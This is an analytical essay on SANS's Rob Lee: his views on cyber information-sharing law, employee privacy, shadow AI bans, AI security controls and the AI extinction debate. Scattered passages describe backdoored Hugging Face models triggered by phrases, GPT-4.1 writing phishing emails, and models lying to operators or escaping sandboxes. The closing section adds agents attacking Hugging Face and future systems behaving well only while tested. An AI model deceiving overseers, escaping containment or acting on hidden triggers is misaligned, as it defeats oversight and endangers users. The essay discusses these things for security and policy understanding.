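Employers have previously used security as a reason to read private messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer monitored his messages, including some to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts had mentioned the need to protect the company's computers, although nobody suggested he had put them at risk. The European court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to check whether an employer gave warning, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A general immunity for security monitoring could let employers avoid those checks.

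Pooled data is also dangerous when it leaks. Managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and in 2019 a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for several hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million the next year. These were personnel notes and not security logs, but an AI that reads everyone's email could assemble similar records on every employee that an intruder would want.

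Data that a company collects for defence can also serve other purposes. Under the 2015 act, the US government may use the threat information it receives to investigate some crimes that have little to do with hacking, such as the theft of trade secrets. Each of these uses is defensible, but they show how an exception made for cybersecurity can expand beyond it.

At a follow-up session to the 2026 keynote, Lee warned that companies' AI logs contain personal health information, questions about drugs and conversations about suicide, according to SANS Institute's *The Deep Dive*. He asked whether a business should be comfortable with that kind of insight into people.

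Lee answers the privacy objection by saying he doesn't want looser privacy laws, only exceptions that are narrow, transparent and auditable. This is a reasonable principle, and an audit might well have caught the H&M files. It does less for someone like Bărbulescu, because an audit comes after somebody has read the messages, and if the employer acted in good faith, immunity could leave the employee unable to sue. In his posts Lee doesn't say whether an employer could discipline people for what a security AI finds in their email. Banning that and setting a deadline for deleting the data would make it much easier to believe that the exceptions would be narrow.

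### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Congress has struggled to keep even the protection that American defenders already had. The 2015 act expired on 30 September 2025, Congress revived it on 12 November, and it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

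Lee exaggerated when he wrote in December 2025 that without this protection, information sharing "slows to nothing". The act had just lapsed for six weeks, and sharing had continued, although companies had to reassess their legal risks, as Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) noted. A permanent lapse could do more damage, because six weeks is a short test and companies may have expected Congress to renew the act.

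Thirty-five business groups have since asked Congress for a ten-year renewal. Much like Lee, they argue that AI finds and exploits weaknesses at machine speed, so defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House put the renewal in its defence bill and the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul will support a long renewal only with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The dispute has little to do with AI or employees' privacy. A straightforward renewal would not include the wider immunity that Lee wants.

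In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws meant to cut the cost of compliance. One change would have helped Lee's side considerably. Data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual, so the GDPR might not have applied at all to a security firm that received coded login records. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

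The member states agreed with him. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition. It adds standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. These could clarify how to pool login records safely. The position would also stop requiring consent for cookies that keep a user's device secure and make cyber incident reporting more uniform. White describes no general exception for defensive AI. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

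## His case against banning AI at work, and the weaknesses he saw in AI systems

Lee blames security teams as well as legislators. In *The Framework of No*, he recalls that Mary K. Pratt of the trade publication CSO asked him what framework those teams were using to secure AI, and he answered, half joking, "the framework of no". He now uses the phrase for security teams' habit of banning a technology they can't easily secure, then waiting for clarity that never comes. Employees still have deadlines, so they open personal ChatGPT accounts, and the company has no record of what they type into them. If something leaks, nobody can tell which AI system was involved.

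Lee argued against banning AI at work on several podcasts, including *Sunlight on Shadow AI*, an episode of Agents of Scale with Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier. According to the show notes, security should act "like a lifeguard, not a jailer". In a SANS Institute post about the conversation, Lee told security leaders to approve three AI tools, let employees use them, and stay available to answer questions.

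Lee describes his alternative to a ban most fully in *Sunlight AI*, where he sorts a company's data by colour. Public information is green, and staff can put it into an AI tool at once if they tell security how they are using it. Internal presentations and draft contracts are yellow. For these, someone from security spends about 15 minutes checking that the employee has a paid account, has stopped the vendor from training on the conversations, and hasn't connected the tool to all the company's files. Health records, customers' finances and trade secrets are red and need a proper review. The company then moves a team that already uses AI to company accounts, turns on logging, and spends four weeks watching what goes wrong.

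Most of this is cheap and sensible. But Lee claims, without evidence, that a tool with half its functions switched off causes more shadow AI than no tool. That is hard to reconcile with his advice to leave file connections off until someone understands them.

### Where the 96% and the 70% came from

In his December 2025 post on the congressional hearing, Lee wrote that "96% of employees use AI tools" and that 70% use them without permission. He gave no source for either number.

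The 96% may be a different statistic misremembered. In *Sunlight AI*, Lee cites March 2024 research by Cyberhaven, a data security company, in which 96% of AI use at work went to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. That figure measures which tools people choose, not how many people use AI. The 70% resembles a result in ManageEngine's *The Shadow AI Surge*, where 70% of IT decision-makers said they had found people using AI without authorisation, so a manager who had caught one employee would count. It also resembles a figure from Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative. Its *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees had at some point used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work.

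The best independent comparison is a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies (KPMG, *Shadow AI is already here*, 2025). In December 2025 and January 2026, Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of larger organisations in 12 countries. More than 70% used AI every week, and up to a third did so without IT oversight (HCAMag, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). The surveys measured different things, but they suggest that between a third and a half of employees were doing what Lee describes. That is a large enough share that he did not need to say 70%. In *Sunlight AI* he had cited a reasonable survey by Software AG, in which three-quarters of workers used AI and half used unapproved tools.

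Lee was also careless with a third figure. In *Shadow AI and the Leadership Gap*, he says that roughly 90% of employees use AI without telling their IT department, and credits MIT's Project NANDA. Fortune (2025) reported that NANDA found workers at more than 90% of *companies* used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Lee had quoted the finding correctly in *The Framework of No*.

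A harder problem for Lee's argument is that much shadow AI seems to arise in organisations with no AI policy, whereas he writes that it exists because of the Framework of No. In KPMG's survey, only 41% of employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 39% of the organisations surveyed used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy. Showing that bans cause shadow AI would require comparing companies that ban AI with similar companies that allow it, and none of these surveys does that. Lee's remedy would still help a company with no policy, since it has no logs either.

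### When a ban makes sense

Lee's best evidence that bans fail also comes from Software AG. According to TechRadar's *Shadow AI isn't going anywhere, so businesses should just give in*, 46% of workers said they would keep using their AI tools even if their employer banned them (Lee gives 48%). That is nearly as many as were already using unapproved tools. But it is easier to say this in a survey than to defy a real ban, which comes with blocked websites and the threat of dismissal. An employee who has to use a private phone also can't paste in a hundred pages of contracts as quickly. A ban would probably reduce AI use but make what remains harder to see. Whether that is better for the employer depends on how much damage one leak can do.

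Putting company data into AI tools can do considerable damage. In 2023 Samsung banned tools like ChatGPT after its engineers pasted source code into it. Lee points out that Samsung later moved towards allowing them again under tighter controls. This supports his case, but the ban also gave the company time to build those controls. Help Net Security's *Employees are quietly bringing AI to work and leaving security behind* reports that 32% of employees had entered confidential client data into AI tools without confirming that the company allowed it. Cyberhaven found that 27.4% of the data employees put into AI tools was sensitive. Lee concludes that companies can approve the other 72.6% today. They can, but employees have to tell sensitive data from the rest before they submit it, and people evidently get this wrong.

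Hospitals, law firms and defence contractors have an even stronger case for restricting AI, because the secrets they hold belong to patients, clients and governments who never agreed to an experiment. Lee likes to compare AI at work to a playground, where a parent on a bench steps in if a child gets hurt. A scraped knee heals, but a hospital can't get leaked records back, even if its logs show which ones they were.

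Lee puts such data in the red category, but even there he wants security to "get to yes" within two or three weeks. A team that still says no must describe the problem anonymously on Reddit and wait three days to see whether strangers know a solution. This is a good way to find an option the team has missed, but strangers are poorly placed to judge whether patient records may go to a vendor, because they haven't read the contract and wouldn't have to pay any fine.

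He also cites IBM's finding that breaches cost about $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Shadow AI may make breaches more expensive, or companies with a lot of it may be careless in other ways, but the finding can't show that permitting AI works better than a well-enforced ban. He again applies a figure too broadly when he writes that 97% of organisations lack basic access controls for AI, because IBM's 97% covered only organisations that had reported a security incident involving AI.

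### Keys, downloaded models and GPT-4.1

Early in 2025, an interviewer for Modus Create asked Lee whether companies should worry about quantum computers breaking their encryption. He said they should worry first about exposed API keys and AI models from Hugging Face.

An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies a customer's software to an AI service. If a developer leaves one in published code, whoever finds it can use the service at the customer's expense and may reach the customer's data. Hugging Face is a site where anyone can upload a model. Some model files can run hidden code on the computer that loads them, and someone may have trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Lee gave no cases, but researchers had found malicious models on the site by 2024. Companies already know a good deal about handling similar problems, such as lost passwords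 and infected downloads.

A model can also be untrustworthy even if no one has tampered with the file. In his December post, Lee described CrowdStrike's research on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which a witness had raised at the hearing. DeepSeek normally wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time, but 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet. Lee used this to argue against bans, saying that a security team that refuses all AI won't find out that its developers are using DeepSeek. This is one of his better arguments, although a team could find out from its network logs while keeping the ban.

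Lee's most specific criticism was of OpenAI. On We're In!, he said his side had tested GPT-4.1 against its predecessor, which he called "4.0" and which was presumably GPT-4o, but he published no scores. He said the older model's guardrails "didn't exist" in GPT-4.1, which wrote phishing emails on request. He didn't think OpenAI had removed them on purpose. He thought the company was rushing to stay competitive and satisfy investors, and had not tested enough.

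Outside testing supports a milder claim, that GPT-4.1's guardrails were weaker but had not disappeared. SplxAI, a company that probes AI systems for weaknesses, ran about 1,000 simulated cases in April 2025 and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI offered another explanation, that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more literally and therefore needs more explicit prohibitions. OpenAI released the model without its usual safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That decision is equally consistent with the haste Lee described and with a judgment that a modest upgrade needed less scrutiny, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which it was.

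Lee concluded in the Earley AI Podcast's *AI Security, Shadow IT, and the Governance Reset with Rob Lee* (March 2026) that a customer can't rely on a vendor's guardrails staying the same from one version to the next. He advised companies to add their own rules that an agent cannot break, no matter who gives it orders, and to treat an agent like a new employee, who doesn't get access to every financial system on the first day.

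### What the SANS blueprint does about them

Lee's general answer is the SANS Secure AI Blueprint, which he divides into three parts in *Own AI Securely with SANS*. "Protect AI" is for the engineers and security staff who defend AI systems, "Utilize AI" covers security teams' own use of AI, and "Govern AI" is for executives and boards.

Protect deals most directly with the weaknesses he had named. It is based on SANS's Critical AI Security Guidelines, which have six categories of control. Access controls limit what each key can open and monitor for unauthorised use. For downloaded models, Lee wants engineers to check the file's integrity and run the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, before connecting it to anything important. Inference security addresses weak guardrails. The company filters the model's inputs and outputs, limits what the model can do, and requires a person to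 approve actions that can't be undone. The remaining categories are data controls, monitoring and deployment.

Govern adds an "AI bill of materials", a running inventory of every model, dataset and API connection the company uses. After news of a poisoned model or a flaw in DeepSeek, a company would check this inventory to see whether it was affected. Utilize is mainly about responding to fast attackers, but Lee also complains there that most security operations centres don't monitor what people ask AI systems or what agents do.

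None of these controls protects a system the company doesn't know about, so the blueprint depends on employees admitting what they use. The best reason to take Lee's criticism of the Framework of No seriously is that employees who expect punishment won't report their tools, and the company's inventory will then be less complete than it looks.

The document needed more care. Lee names governance as the sixth category of the guidelines on one page and model security as the sixth on another. His table of AI laws lists California's frontier AI safety bill as enacted in September 2024, but the governor vetoed it that month. The table also includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025. Each part of the document leads to a list of SANS courses.

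SANS's own survey shows how hard the last two parts, governing AI and using it in defence, are in practice. Bromiley reports that the share of security teams with a role in governing AI rose from 68% to 76% between 2025 and 2026, but the share with a formal programme for AI risk barely changed. Half of security leaders said they had such a programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. About two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year.

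### Training, jobs and judgement

Lee thinks companies should train people before they buy products. He told Modus Create that treating security as a set of tasks anyone can learn in weeks is like reducing neurosurgery to cutting, removing and stitching. He recommends studying for 30 minutes to an hour every day, and takes his motto of learning, unlearning and relearning from the futurist Alvin Toffler. In *Cybersecurity in the AI Era*, he recommends training in "Applied Data Science & Machine Learning for Cybersecurity", a title nearly identical to that of a SANS course.

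By his own account, Lee told about 300 security professionals at a Denver conference in March 2024 that he was struggling with AI, and asked them to close their eyes and raise a hand if they were faking their knowledge of it. All but about ten raised a hand. He believes many bans on AI come from this embarrassment, since refusing a tool is easier than admitting one doesn't understand it. He urges security chiefs to say "I don't know".

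On We're In!, he compared AI to the invention of writing and predicted that people would divide their lives into before and after AI. He expects jobs to change and new ones to appear, and gave the example of the personal trainer, a job that would have baffled an earlier generation. The example shows that new kinds of work appear, but it doesn't show that people who lose their jobs will get the new ones. *The Framework of No* opens with Accenture's chief executive telling investors that the company was parting with staff for whom reskilling "is not a viable path". SC Media's headline on the SANS research that Lee presented in 2026 was that AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles.

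That matters for his faith in experts, because experts start out in entry-level roles. In Cyber Leaders' *The Human Edge of AI*, released on 15 August 2025, he and Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discussed, among other things, where human judgement still counts and how AI affects the way people think. Lee had told Modus Create that AI multiplies what skilled people can do but, without them, becomes a weapon for attackers. Under the blueprint, people verify an AI's findings, which takes skill that they can only build through practice. One respondent to SANS's 2026 survey worried that if staff stop exercising their abilities, they won't be able to take over when the AI fails. Daily reading won't fix that, so companies would have to keep giving junior staff investigations that an AI could finish sooner.

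### Security and the debate about extinction

In 2025, Lee's warnings about AI mostly concerned criminals misusing it and companies rushing it out. On 17 September 2026, he addressed the fear that AI could kill everyone, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called a 10% chance of this within a decade "not unreasonable" and had briefed US senators with the researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) calls himself an "apocaloptimist", a word from a documentary. He thinks the risk is above zero but catastrophe is not inevitable.

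Lee tests whether people believe such numbers by asking who is cashing out their retirement savings. This is a poor test, because someone who puts the risk at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, and spending the money early doesn't reduce the danger.

His distinction between safety and security is more useful. He compares AI to a teenager learning to drive. Safety teaches the rules of the road, and security makes sure the brakes and seatbelts work. For a company, safety defines how the system should behave, while security tests whether the controls around it work. When a model lies to its operators or breaks out of a sandbox, Lee wants forensic investigators to establish what happened, as they would after any intrusion. He objected that none of the three people briefing the senators had made a career of such investigations.

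He also asks that scenarios account for costs. He argues that an AI that took over the internet would need enormous computing power, and would either run on a metered account that the provider can shut off or leave its owner with a large bill for chips and electricity. But criminals use other people's accounts and machines, which is why Lee had warned companies about exposed API keys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

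Safety researchers have a good answer to his main complaint. Some of them already do forensics. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent about $400,000 on AI usage over six days to reconstruct what the agents had done. The researchers' deeper worry is about a future system that is more capable than the people guarding it, pursues aims people didn't intend, and behaves well for as long as it knows it is being tested. Investigators can work out what an agent did from its traces, but predicting what the next model will do requires studying the model itself. If the first serious failure were bad enough, there might be no chance to investigate it and do better next time.
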